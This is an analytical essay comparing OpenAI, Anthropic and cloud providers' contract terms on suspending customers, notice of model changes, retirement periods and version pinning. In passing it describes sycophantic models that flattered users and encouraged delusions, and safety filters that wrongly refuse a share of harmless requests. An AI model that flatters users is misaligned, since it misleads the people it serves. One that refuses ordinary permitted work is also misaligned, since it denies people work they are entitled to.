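A new version of OpenAI's general agreement replaced the May 2025 text on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas summarises its grounds for suspension as legal requirement, violation of the agreement or policies, and necessity to prevent harm. That sounds wider than the old definition because it doesn't mention the customer's use. But a language model wrote the summary, and "necessity to prevent harm" could just as well be shorthand for a Security Emergency.

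A version for US government customers provides better evidence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, approved it on 30 April 2026, four months after the new general agreement took effect. It keeps the OpenAI definition of a Security Emergency word for word. The general agreement therefore probably has the definition too, though the GSA and OpenAI may have worked from the 2025 text. A business with a 2026 contract can check by looking for the words "by Customer or a Customer End User" in the definition.

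The federal version narrows the rest of the clause by removing breach of the agreement as a ground for suspending an agency's access and limiting any suspension to the time reasonably necessary to deal with its cause. (An addendum still mentions suspension for breach and subjects it to the federal disputes process, but this looks like a leftover from the standard terms.) OpenAI must keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending.

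Under the addendum, a material reduction in the services also cannot take effect for the government without its prior express consent. If section 8 does not cover a faulty model, OpenAI can still use its power to update the services for ordinary customers. A federal agency would have to agree to the change, unless the replacement is good enough that the change isn't a material reduction. If an agency used a dangerous model only for harmless paperwork and refused to give it up, OpenAI might have no clear contractual right to withdraw it until a law required it to. Neither side is likely to have intended this. Agencies would normally consent, but OpenAI would have to ask even when it needed to act quickly.

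### Anthropic's commercial terms

Under section I.3 of its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend access if it "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a risk to or attack on any of the services, that the customer or a user is breaking the usage rules, or that serving the customer is illegal or would materially raise its costs. It may also suspend access if one of its suppliers cuts it off. Several of these triggers don't depend on the customer's conduct, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, can clearly suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong.

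Anthropic's clause covers risks to its services, so it still fits awkwardly with dangers that come from a model. It clearly applies if an agent breaks into Anthropic's own systems, because that threatens the service. It applies less clearly if a model gives someone workable instructions for making a poison, because that endangers other people without disrupting the service. OpenAI's older terms covered harm to "any third party", but Anthropic's trigger for suspension has no such wording.

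Anthropic could reasonably argue that its clause covers a model that helps to poison people. The clause doesn't limit the kind of risk, and such a model also threatens the service because it might lead to lawsuits, government orders or the loss of a cloud supplier. Anthropic need only reasonably believe that such a risk exists. When the meaning of a standard contract is in real doubt, many legal systems interpret it against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's terms provide that neither party is considered the drafter, which is meant to remove that advantage from the customer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such provision.

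The trigger probably covers a grave danger to the public but not a milder fault such as flattery, which threatens neither the service nor its legality. Anthropic did not write the clause with recent models in mind, since its May 2024 terms contain almost the same sentence.

The cost trigger, which allows suspension when serving a customer would cause a material increase in Anthropic's costs, may be useful for safety, although customers are likely to see it as the most commercial trigger on the list. Suppose Anthropic could run a model safely only if a second model checked every answer, and this raised computing costs by a fifth. Anthropic could then arguably suspend access under this trigger without making any argument about risk. But it could do the same if electricity became expensive, and the clause does not define "material".

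The standard of belief is also ambiguous, because "reasonably" could apply to both verbs or only to "believes". Anthropic would need good grounds in every case under the first reading, but could rely on a bare determination under the second. The first is more natural, since a duty to believe reasonably would be pointless if Anthropic could avoid it by calling its belief a determination.

Anthropic's notice requirement is weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic must use reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume service, "as soon as reasonably possible" after the cause "is cured, where curable". The timing most sensibly applies only to resuming service, but it could be read to cover notice too, in which case a customer might learn why its product had stopped only after the problem was over. On either reading, Anthropic doesn't have to warn customers in advance. The clause also doesn't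 say what happens to a model that Anthropic can't repair. Suspending such a model would have no natural end and would amount to withdrawing it.

Anthropic accepts no liability for anything the customer suffers because of a "Service Suspension". The general cap on its liability is less strict, limiting what it pays to twelve months' fees. However, the terms define a Service Suspension by the triggers that allow Anthropic to suspend service. If none of the triggers applied, the stoppage was not a Service Suspension, and the customer could argue that only the general cap limits Anthropic's liability.

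### The clauses side by side

| Part | OpenAI, May 2025 | OpenAI, federal version of April 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Legal requirement; any breach; Security Emergency | Legal requirement; Security Emergency | Risk to or attack on the services; breach of rules on use; illegality; material rise in cost; loss of a supplier |
| Standard of belief | Suspension must be necessary in a Security Emergency; no separate test for breach | Suspension must be necessary in a Security Emergency | Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines"; none for loss of a supplier |
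| Scope | Limit or suspend access; reasonable efforts to tailor narrowly in a Security Emergency | As in May 2025 | Any portion or all of the services; no duty to tailor |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts beforehand, with an exception | As in May 2025 | Reasonable efforts; no duty to warn beforehand |
| Restoration | Reasonable efforts to help once the customer has resolved the cause | Also limited to as long as reasonably necessary | Reasonable efforts once the cause is cured, where curable |
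| Liability | General limits | General limits, with more exceptions | None for a Service Suspension |

Businesses that use these models through a cloud company are also subject to that company's terms. In 2025, the general terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft covered AI along with storage and computing, though they may have changed since. Like OpenAI's, Amazon's terms allowed suspension when a customer's use posed a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Google's were better suited to a faulty model because they allowed suspension for misuse and also when Google reasonably believed it was needed to protect the service, its infrastructure or other customers. Microsoft's allowed it mainly for material breach by the customer.

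### Suspending one customer and withdrawing a model from all

Every clause in the table gives the provider a right against one customer. A provider that uses such clauses to withdraw a model from ten thousand customers is legally making ten thousand suspensions, and it needs a valid trigger for each. This is easy when the trigger is a fact about the provider or the law, which applies to every customer, but difficult when the trigger is a particular customer's conduct.

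| Event | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's user seeks help with a weapon | That customer only | That customer only |
| Attackers break into the provider's servers | No, unless they use a customer's account | All customers affected |
| A published trick gets past a model's safeguards | Customers whose use creates a risk | All, if the danger is grave enough to threaten the service |
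| A model harms vulnerable people in ordinary use | Customers with such users, arguably | Doubtful |
| A law forbids the provider to offer the model | All customers | All customers |
| Safe operation becomes much more expensive | No | All customers, arguably |

Only the legal triggers clearly support a general withdrawal under both companies' clauses, and their reach depends on the scope of the law or order. Anthropic's clause is broader because it also has triggers for risk and cost. OpenAI's suspension clause is a poor basis for a general safety withdrawal, and the company would do better to rely on its power to update the services.

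OpenAI could also argue that withdrawing one model is not a suspension. The agreement gives the customer access to "Services", defined as what OpenAI makes available for purchase or use in the customer's account, and does not name any model. A customer that loses GPT-5 but can still call every other model has arguably kept its access. The insurer could reply that OpenAI also warrants that the services will match the published documentation in all material respects. If the documentation lists a later shutdown date for a snapshot, withdrawing it early looks like a failure to match, though OpenAI controls the documentation and can change the date.

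OpenAI's May 2025 agreement treats anything labelled alpha, beta, preview or early access as a beta service, which OpenAI may change at any time without notice and for which it accepts no liability. Customers who build on a preview model therefore have little ground for complaint if it is suddenly withdrawn. A provider that suspects a model may need emergency changes can protect itself by labelling it a preview.

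The two contracts also differ in what happens if a suspension clause does not apply. Anthropic may end its agreement with any customer for convenience on 30 days' notice, so a customer that successfully disputed a suspension might gain only a month. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can terminate only for an uncured material breach, insolvency or the end of the customer's business, so a customer with a fixed term has a stronger interest in arguing that section 8 does not cover its case.

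### How broad the wording should be

The main argument for broad wording is speed. If a model starts helping people attack hospitals, the provider shouldn't have to wait while a lawyer decides whether the attacks are "use by Customer" or a "risk to the Services". Clauses that list specific dangers also go out of date. A careful drafter in 2024 would have listed weapons, hacking and attacks on servers, but probably not a model so sycophantic that it encouraged delusions, like the one OpenAI released in 2025. The provider may also hold evidence it can't share, such as other customers' records, so a clause that required it to prove its case before acting would often prevent it from acting.

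Broad wording also affects how readily a provider suspends a model. A provider that must pay for every mistaken suspension will hesitate when it is only 60% sure that a model is dangerous, even if the possible harm is so large that it should act at 10%. Some protection from liability therefore makes sense.

However, a clause with no test of necessity allows the provider to do more than the danger requires. Anthropic's terms let it suspend any portion or all of its services if it reasonably believes there is a risk to one of them. Anthropic does not have to consider whether a tighter classifier would be enough, or whether the insurer's use has any connection with the risk. It may well consider both, since it has no commercial reason to drive away a customer, but the customer cannot require it to. Such a broad clause also makes it hard to tell a commercial decision from a safety decision, particularly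 where the same sentence covers both cost and danger.

Full exclusion of liability gives a provider less reason to be careful. Providers do make mistakes. In 2026, five researchers lost access to OpenAI's security programme although, by the company's own account, they had done nothing wrong. If a similar error left a business without its main product for a week, the business would bear the whole loss under an exclusion like Anthropic's, provided the error was reasonable. The provider would lose only a week's fees and some goodwill.

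A provider can act quickly and still apply the test of necessity. OpenAI's clause contains both the test and a right to act without warning, and a provider can apply the test in minutes by asking whether a smaller measure would stop the harm. The test mostly matters afterward, when the provider has to justify blocking the insurer's harmless requests while it repairs a fault that doesn't affect them. Customers mainly need limits on the scope and duration of a suspension, and they gain little from a narrow trigger that leaves a dangerous model running. OpenAI has used both a broad trigger and limits on the response, though in different contracts. Its older terms covered any credible risk of harm, whatever the source, while its 2025 agreement includes the test of necessity and the duty to tailor.

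## Notice of model changes and its safety exceptions

OpenAI's suspension clause may not cover a fault in the model itself, so the company would probably rely on its power to update the service. Under that power, it must tell customers about some changes, but it need not do so in advance. Longer notice periods, such as six months before a model retires, appear mainly on web pages that the provider can edit.

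### Which promises bind the provider

A customer may find a promise of notice in the main agreement, in an order form or in a published retirement policy. The main agreement and the order form bind both sides, although the provider usually keeps a right to amend the main agreement. The order form records what one customer buys and for how long, and a large customer can use it to negotiate a longer notice period. The provider writes the retirement policy alone, and the policy is binding only if the contract incorporates it.

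OpenAI's agreement warrants that the services will match their documentation, and the retirement policy is part of the documentation site. If OpenAI promised six months' notice there and gave three, a customer could call that a breach of warranty. OpenAI could reply that the warranty covers what the services do, not how the company announces its plans. The customer has an arguable claim, but it would be unwise to plan a product around it.

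Anthropic's customers have a weaker claim to notice. Anthropic names the usage policy and the pricing page, among other documents, as part of its commercial terms, but not the retirement page. It also disclaims any warranty that arises from a course of dealing, so a customer would struggle to argue that years of regular notice had created a right to it.

Both contracts protect customers better against price changes than against model changes. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of changes to its terms, except those that respond to a change in law, which take effect at once. It also sets a 30-day period for changes to its published prices, though the wording may let a new price apply sooner once a customer has received notice. Its terms contain no clause on model changes. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, new prices take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them, but the agreement sets no lead time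 for removing a function.

### OpenAI's clause on updates

Under section 2.3 of the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may update the services periodically. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI must email the customer at the address on the customer's account. Within five business days of receiving that notice, the customer may terminate the agreement by giving 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas quotes the same termination sentence from the version dated 1 January 2026, so OpenAI seems to have kept the clause.

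The clause needs no safety exception because it does not require OpenAI to notify customers before the update. It also sets no deadline for notice afterward, though a customer could object if an email came weeks late, because the customer would have been running a reduced service without knowing.

The five days are also too short for most customers to make an informed choice. Suppose the insurer gets an email on a Monday about a change to the model that reads its claims. It must decide whether to leave by the following Monday, but testing the changed service on old claims and comparing it with a competitor's could take a month.

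The right to leave also depends on whether OpenAI judges the update to be material, because the five days start when the customer receives the notice. If OpenAI thinks a change is immaterial and sends no notice, the customer can't start the process itself and would have to claim that OpenAI had broken its duty to notify, which is slower and less certain.

A neighbouring clause on security sets a stricter deadline. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures as a whole, the customer may terminate within five business days of the update. The clause does not require OpenAI to announce the update, so a customer may learn of it only after the right to terminate under this clause has expired.

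### Whether a stricter filter reduces functionality

Tightening a safety classifier is among the most common safety corrections, so it matters whether it triggers the duty to notify. In the earlier example, a stricter filter refused 40 of the insurer's 200 daily injury claims. The insurer would argue that the service it had bought to read such claims now refused to read a fifth of them.

OpenAI would answer that the clause covers the functionality of "the Services", not of one customer's product, and that the services still handle the same kinds of requests. It could add that the agreement forbids customers from bypassing "safety mitigations", which suggests that these measures are part of what customers buy. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the services will meet a customer's requirements.

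Whether a change materially reduces the service should depend on the change's size and kind. If wrongful refusals rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of harmless requests, few people would call the reduction material. If OpenAI switches off code execution, the reduction is clear. A filter that refuses all requests on a lawful subject is closer to removing a feature, because customers can no longer do something they could do before.

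The insurer falls in between. It has lost a fifth of its injury claims but only 2% of all its claims, and the wording favours OpenAI because it measures the loss across the services. The same filter would do far more harm to a company that makes software only for personal-injury lawyers, but that company's argument would be just as weak. OpenAI can therefore tighten most filters without triggering section 2.3, and customers may learn of the change only from their own refusal rates.

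### Published retirement periods

The retirement policies are more specific than the contracts. They set minimum periods, and each has an exception that lets the provider act faster.

| Policy | Generally available models | Preview models | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | At least 6 months; at least 3 for specialised variants and image models | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | Safety or compliance concerns |
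| Microsoft, May 2026 | At least 60 days | At least 30 days | Compliance or security issues |

In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, though it may have changed the figure since.

Microsoft's customers get more warning than its 60-day notice suggests, because Microsoft sets the retirement date of a generally available model at launch, 18 months ahead. In July 2025 that period was 365 days, according to an earlier copy of Microsoft's policy. But the insurer can't test a replacement until Microsoft names one, about 90 to 120 days before retirement. Microsoft says it waits because a model chosen earlier might not be the best one by the time customers move. Customers with reserved capacity get about 30 days to test the replacement in their own region.

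Some customers could not test the replacement in their usual setting. When Microsoft retired two snapshots of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which until then had not been available as a standard deployment in any region. Those customers could have tried GPT-5.1 beforehand only through another type of deployment, which may process data elsewhere. An insurer that must keep claims data in one region would have known the date of the change but been unable to run a realistic test before it.

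OpenAI's exception for "safety" easily covers a model that encourages delusions, but Microsoft's exception for "compliance or security issues" may not, unless a law forbids the behaviour. When its exception applies, Microsoft can retire a model with "shortened notice", which it calls an emergency retirement. It sets no minimum notice period and refers customers to the Azure terms for details. Neither company promises on its policy page to explain why it used its exception.

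These notice periods do not protect people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users fifteen days' notice. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April. Both groups could still use GPT-4o through the API, but an office worker who drafts letters in ChatGPT is unlikely to switch to it.

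Notices can also go unread. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using the model, and Microsoft writes to the subscription's owners, who may not be the people running the product. Software can check the dates instead, since both companies publish them through their APIs. But Microsoft's labels are easy to misread, because its documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works for existing customers, while its API uses "Deprecated" for one that no longer responds to requests.

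### How firm the published periods are

OpenAI changed its policy twice to customers' disadvantage between August and November 2026. In August, it promised to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety or compliance required a faster retirement. By 18 November, it had removed that sentence. OpenAI still gives a general assurance that it will notify customers by email and in the documentation, but it no longer says how early an urgent notice would come.

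The other change concerned image models, which the August policy did not mention. A generally available image model therefore seemed to qualify for six months' notice, but the November policy puts image models in the three-month class. On 10 November OpenAI announced that gpt-image-2, whose snapshot dates from April 2026, would shut down on 10 February 2027. This gave three months' notice to any customer who had chosen the model in the summer expecting six.

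OpenAI has also departed from the policy without changing it. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and their "mini" versions, would leave the API on 14 January 2027. These are general-purpose models with no "preview" in their names, and they do not resemble OpenAI's examples of specialised variants. The six-month minimum should therefore apply, as it did when OpenAI retired the GPT-5 snapshots. OpenAI does not explain on its page why it gave only three months. It may have used the safety exception without saying so, classed these models differently, or treated the minimum as a target.

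OpenAI usually gave about three months' notice before retiring preview models in 2025 and 2026, though its policy allows as little as two weeks. The published notice periods are a fair guide to usual practice, but they do not protect customers in unusual cases.

### The cloud companies' twelve months

Cloud companies promise much longer notice in their contracts for their services in general. In 2025, Amazon's customer agreement required Amazon to give at least twelve months' notice before discontinuing material functionality of a service the customer was using, or changing an interface in a way that would break the customer's software. Amazon was exempt if giving notice would create a security or intellectual property problem, be economically or technically burdensome, or cause it to break the law.

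Google Cloud's terms in 2025 also promised twelve months' notice, unless Google replaced the service with a materially similar one. Google could still make changes needed to comply with the law, address a material security risk or avoid a substantial economic or technical burden. Either company may have revised its wording since.

These promises also covered AI services, but they probably did not protect any single model. Amazon Bedrock offers dozens of models, and the service works much as before if Amazon removes one. Amazon seems to have read its promise that way, because its 2025 Bedrock policy gave only six months' notice before retiring a model. Google could usually rely on its exception for similar replacements, since a newer Gemini model does broadly what the older one did. The insurer might find that the new model misreads its claims, but the replacement only has to be "materially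 similar", not identical. A customer would have a stronger case if the cloud company dropped the only model that could do a certain job, such as transcribing a particular language.

### Preview models

Notice periods give customers little protection when they use preview models. OpenAI counts these models as beta services, and the May 2025 agreement lets it change them without notice and gives customers no right to leave over the change. The OpenAI service terms also exclude beta services from any duty to indemnify the customer, for example against copyright claims. At Microsoft, even the weights of a preview model may change. When Microsoft retires a preview model, it moves deployments to a replacement or ends them, and customers cannot opt out.

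The preview label makes sense for a model that the provider has not finished testing. But when the newest and most capable models carry it, a business that wants them must give up its notice rights. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025, announced its retirement from the API in April and removed it in July. Google sold Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview for part of 2025 before making it generally available. Advice to keep previews out of live products is hard to follow when competitors may already be using such a model.

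OpenAI's newest general models in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were both released on 17 November. Neither has "preview" in its name on endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support. OpenAI's retirement policy uses the name to identify preview models, so these two should qualify for six months' notice.

The contract uses a different test. Its beta rules also cover early access, so they could apply to a model with an ordinary name. If OpenAI first released a model to a few approved companies and described this as early access, the contract would allow OpenAI to change the model without notice, while the retirement policy would treat it as generally available or leave its status unclear. A customer in that position should ask OpenAI in writing which rules apply.

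### A statutory comparison from the EU

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1150, on fairness for businesses that use online platforms, has its own exceptions to advance notice. It applies to services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. It almost certainly does not cover an ordinary model API, which does not connect the insurer with its policyholders in that way. It might cover a directory of other companies' apps inside a chatbot.

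Under Article 3, a platform must give its business users at least 15 days' notice of a change to its terms, and longer if they need time for technical or commercial adjustments. A change that breaks this rule is void. The platform may skip the notice period only in two situations:

- a legal or regulatory duty requires the change too soon for the platform to give notice;
- the platform must, exceptionally, deal with an unforeseen and imminent danger in order to protect the service, consumers or business users from fraud, malware, spam, data breaches or other cybersecurity risks.

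Under Article 4, a platform that restricts or suspends its service to a particular business user must give its reasons, including the specific facts, by the time this takes effect. If it ends the whole service for that user, it must normally give its reasons 30 days ahead.

The European exception is much stricter than OpenAI's "safety or compliance concerns". The danger must be unforeseen and imminent, which rules out a fault that the provider has known about for months. Cost is not one of the permitted grounds. But the drafters had fraud and hacking in mind, and a model that flatters a person with delusions presents no cybersecurity risk. Nor would the exception clearly cover a model that explains how to make a poison. An AI version would need to add physical and psychological harm from a model's answers, and apply to changes in the product as well as the terms.

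The regulation has applied since July 2020, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal it as part of a package to simplify digital law. Some provisions would stay in force for a transitional period. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the repeal, so a business that relies on the regulation should check whether they have done so.

### Whether "safety" can hide a commercial motive

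The main objection to safety exceptions is that a provider can use them to save money. An old model takes up machines that could run a newer one, which may earn the provider more. Under OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies, cost alone does not justify short notice, so a provider that wants to act quickly has a reason to describe its motive as safety. Amazon and Google did not have this incentive under their 2025 contracts, which allowed them to cite economic burden. A narrower list of exceptions therefore protects customers better only if someone can check the provider's stated reason.

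The retirement of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to tell whether a provider withdrew a model for safety reasons. OpenAI said it removed the model from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) also notes that the model was known for telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI therefore had a possible safety reason but gave a commercial one. Companies can present a commercial decision as a safety measure, or they can hide a safety motive because publicly saying that a model harms its users invites lawsuits.

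The later API notice is more suspicious, because OpenAI halved its own minimum notice period. Safety would be an odd reason for doing so, since OpenAI left the models running for another 92 days. Microsoft's schedule also suggests that there was no urgent danger. In May 2026, Microsoft listed October 2027 as the retirement date for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that customers had fine-tuned (trained further). Unless Microsoft has changed the date since, those versions would stay in service about nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. A legal duty with a fixed start date or a shortage of capacity could explain the three months' notice. A shortage seems more likely, because a legal duty would probably have affected the versions at Microsoft too.

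Most retirements give less cause for suspicion. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces a 2026 email in which OpenAI gave customers three to six months' notice that it was retiring a batch of older models, and gave only commercial reasons.

Providers have a good reason to change a model without notice when a danger is urgent, because notice can make the danger worse. If a provider announces that it will close a loophole in thirty days, attackers learn that the loophole exists and that they have thirty days to exploit it. Software companies face the same problem, so they usually publish the details of a security flaw only when a fix is ready.

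Delay also does harm when nobody is attacking. In the earlier example of a tighter classifier, the new threshold stopped 150 more dangerous requests a day, so thirty days' notice would have let 4,500 more of them through. If those requests concerned weapons, customers' need for time to test could not justify the delay.

But the reply justifies only the lack of advance warning. Attackers gain little from learning that a loophole has been closed, and customers need to know what changed so that they can retest their products. A provider can also warn customers without describing the fault, for instance by saying that a filter will become stricter that night and that they should watch for refusals. The reply is weaker still for a planned retirement. When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o in the API, it gave up any advantage of surprise and kept the model running for three months, so neither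 part of the reply justifies giving customers three months instead of six.

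## Whether version pinning keeps unsafe models in service

Pinning does not require a provider to keep a dangerous model running. A customer can only pin a version that is on offer, and whoever hosts the model decides which versions to offer. Pinning can prolong milder faults, though, because a customer who stays on an old snapshot does not get the fixes in later ones. And a customer with its own copy of the weights can keep running an unsafe version for as long as it likes.

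### What a pinned name fixes

A pinned name fixes the model's weights. Most of what surrounds them can still change.

| Part of the service | Whether pinning holds it fixed |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, until the version retires |
| The customer's own system prompt | Yes, if the customer keeps it in its own software |
| Hidden instructions from the provider | Only if the provider promises it |
| Safety classifiers | No |
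| Routing and sampling | No |
| Settings such as temperature | Only while the customer stays on the same version of the API |
| Limits on request rates | No |
| Retirement date | No |

Some of these changes are easy to overlook. OpenAI planned to stop storing customers' reusable prompts on its servers on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. It planned to close Evals, its tool for testing models, on the same day. An insurer that had pinned its snapshot but kept its prompt and tests at OpenAI would have to move both, although its model had not changed.

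Anthropic's API also has dated versions. In the version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model, so any request that includes it fails. An insurer that lowered the temperature on an older Claude model therefore has to stay on an older API version as well as an older snapshot.

Changes to safety classifiers usually matter most. Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant runs on a pinned snapshot and receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, of which the provider's filter wrongly blocks 0.5%, or 500. The provider then tightens the filter, and the rate rises to 2%, or 2,000 a day, without any change of version. If staff spend five minutes on each blocked request, their work grows from about 42 hours a day to about 167, or from about five full-time employees to about 21.

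The chain's records would show the same model name before and after the change, so checking the version would not reveal it. Rerunning 100 saved requests might not reveal it either, because at a true refusal rate of 2% there is a 13% chance of seeing no refusals. With 1,000 requests, the chain should see about 20 refusals, up from five before the change.

### Who can switch a model off

| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | By what right |
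|---|---|---|
| Provider's own servers | The provider | Suspension clause, power to update the service, retirement policy |
| Cloud partner's service | The cloud company, and probably the provider through it | The cloud company's terms, and its agreement with the provider |
| Customer's own or isolated environment | The customer, or the company that runs the environment for it | Control of the machines; the provider has at most a claim under its contract |
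| Open weights on anyone's computer | Whoever holds each copy | Control of the machines; the licensor can go to court or ask a website to remove the file |

A provider can stop a pinned snapshot on its own servers as easily as any other model. Doing so may breach a contract, but the customer has no copy to run instead. A few large customers can perhaps use a model for longer, since OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. OpenAI would presumably still run those machines and could stop them.

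Pinning makes more difference when a fault is too mild to justify emergency action. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to agree with users who misread a document, and its successor did not. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and set 30 November 2026 as its last day, so a customer who pinned it at launch could have kept the fault for fourteen months. Anthropic could not easily filter out the faulty answers, because no single one looks dangerous, and it would have little reason to break thousands of working products over them. The insurer might never notice the fault, since its assistant only extracts fields. In an app that people use to talk through medical decisions, the same fault could do real harm before Anthropic retired the version.

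A provider can reduce this problem by telling customers which faults in an old snapshot it has fixed in a newer one. A general recommendation to upgrade gives the medical app no more reason to hurry than it gives the insurer.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

ChatGPT users cannot pin a snapshot, but they got GPT-4o back by complaining after OpenAI removed it at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because of demand from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Restoring the model for everyone on a paid plan took about a week.

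OpenAI later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. That style was close to the flattery that OpenAI had tried to remove in April 2025. The users were not necessarily wrong to want it, since a warm tone is harmless when someone wants help with a short story, and OpenAI gave no sign that it considered the restored model dangerous.

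OpenAI then built some of the warmth into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users choose base styles such as "Friendly". In January 2026 it cited these improvements as a reason it could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But GPT-5.1 itself left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In the forum thread that reproduces *Deprecation notice*, one user complained that newer models had not fully preserved GPT-5.1's behaviour and that power users kept losing stable versions to fall back on.

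GPT-4o has no single end date, because each product and platform has its own.

| Date | Where GPT-4o ends |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT |
| 16 February 2026 | The API alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom GPTs on business plans |
| 1 October 2026 | Microsoft's cloud, except fine-tuned versions |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI's API, May 2024 snapshot |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI's API, remaining snapshots |
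| 1 October 2027 | Fine-tuned versions in Microsoft's cloud |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gives the date for the alias, and Microsoft listed its own dates in June 2026. When OpenAI announced the end of the alias, a spokesperson stressed that the timetable applied only to the API, and the company had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI later removed the model from ChatGPT three days before the alias closed.

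Customers who had pinned a dated snapshot kept GPT-4o for at least eight months longer than people who used it in ChatGPT. This benefit depended on OpenAI's decision to keep selling the snapshots. In October 2026, a developer started a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum and described the January shutdown in the title as "without required notice". In another thread, a poster asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

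### Whether older snapshots are less safe

Pinning would be a serious safety problem if old versions were usually more dangerous than new ones. Amazon Web Services says in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* that newer models are safer, and OpenAI and Anthropic say the same on their retirement pages, but none of the three supports the claim there with a measurement.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In April 2025 the newer version of GPT-4o was the unsafe one, so customers on an older snapshot were better off. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns while its predecessor stayed on sale. That case is also a reason for caution about comparisons of released models. They leave out any newer model that a provider judged too risky to release, so the newer models on sale will look safer than new models in general.

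Newer models are probably somewhat safer than older ones, because developers can learn from each failure and attackers have had longer to find and share wordings that get past an old model's safeguards. The provider can respond with a better classifier, but it may give old models less attention. Anthropic's legacy models, for example, get no further updates. A snapshot's weights never change, so the updates must be to something else, and Anthropic does not explain on its retirement page what they are. If they include safety filters, protection for legacy models would gradually fall behind.

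On the other hand, newer models can do more, so a failure of their safeguards can cause more harm. If an old model answers 50 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and one answer in ten is good enough to help an attacker, it gives 5 useful answers. If its successor answers only 10 of those requests, but six in ten answers are good enough, it gives 6, even though it refuses far more reliably. Other numbers could reverse the result, so "safer" needs a more exact definition than "refuses more often".

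Older versions are probably more prone to flattery and bad advice as a rule, with April 2025 as an exception. For help with cyberattacks or weapons, an old, weak model with poor safeguards may well be less dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards. A customer can test for flattery and bad advice on its own tasks, but it can seldom test whether a model would help with cyberattacks or weapons.

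Outsiders would need both versions running to settle the matter, and retirement removes one of them. Anthropic says one downside of retirement is that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. It also writes that retirement introduces risks to safety and to the welfare of the models. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, which would allow better comparisons but also return any faults in those models to service.

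### The same model at cloud partners

A cloud company can keep selling a snapshot for months after the provider has retired it from its own API. The table compares retirement dates for some models. Microsoft's dates are those it listed in June 2026.

| Model | Provider's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September to 27 November 2026, depending on region | 23 August 2026 | |
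| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 in three Asian regions | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | | 19 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 30 November 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | | | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | | | 6 February 2027 |

The Google dates come from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and, for Sonnet 4.5, from its page on that model. Cloud companies sometimes drop a model before its maker does. Microsoft planned to drop GPT-4.1 three months before OpenAI, but to keep GPT-5 eight weeks longer. In November 2026 a developer asked on the OpenAI Developer Forum whether OpenAI and Azure had different retirement dates for GPT-5 mini, and according to Microsoft's June list they did.

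Some of the differences in retirement dates depend on who operates the service. Anthropic runs its own models on Microsoft's Foundry platform and on one of the two versions that Google Cloud sells, and its own retirement dates apply there. Microsoft had still listed 19 October for Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired on 5 August. A customer who sees two dates should ask the company that operates the service, and plan for the earlier date until that company answers.

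For models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, AWS promises at least six more months of availability after the provider moves a model to the "Legacy" stage. After at least three months in that stage, active customers may have to pay a higher price set by the provider. AWS may also cut off an existing customer that has not used a legacy model for 15 days. An insurer that keeps an old snapshot only as a fallback could therefore lose access just before needing it, unless it regularly sends the model a test request.

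Even the six months are not completely reliable. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, AWS lists the Legacy stage as running from 10 October to 13 November 2026, about five weeks. AWS may have counted time that the model spent in Legacy elsewhere, but it does not say so.

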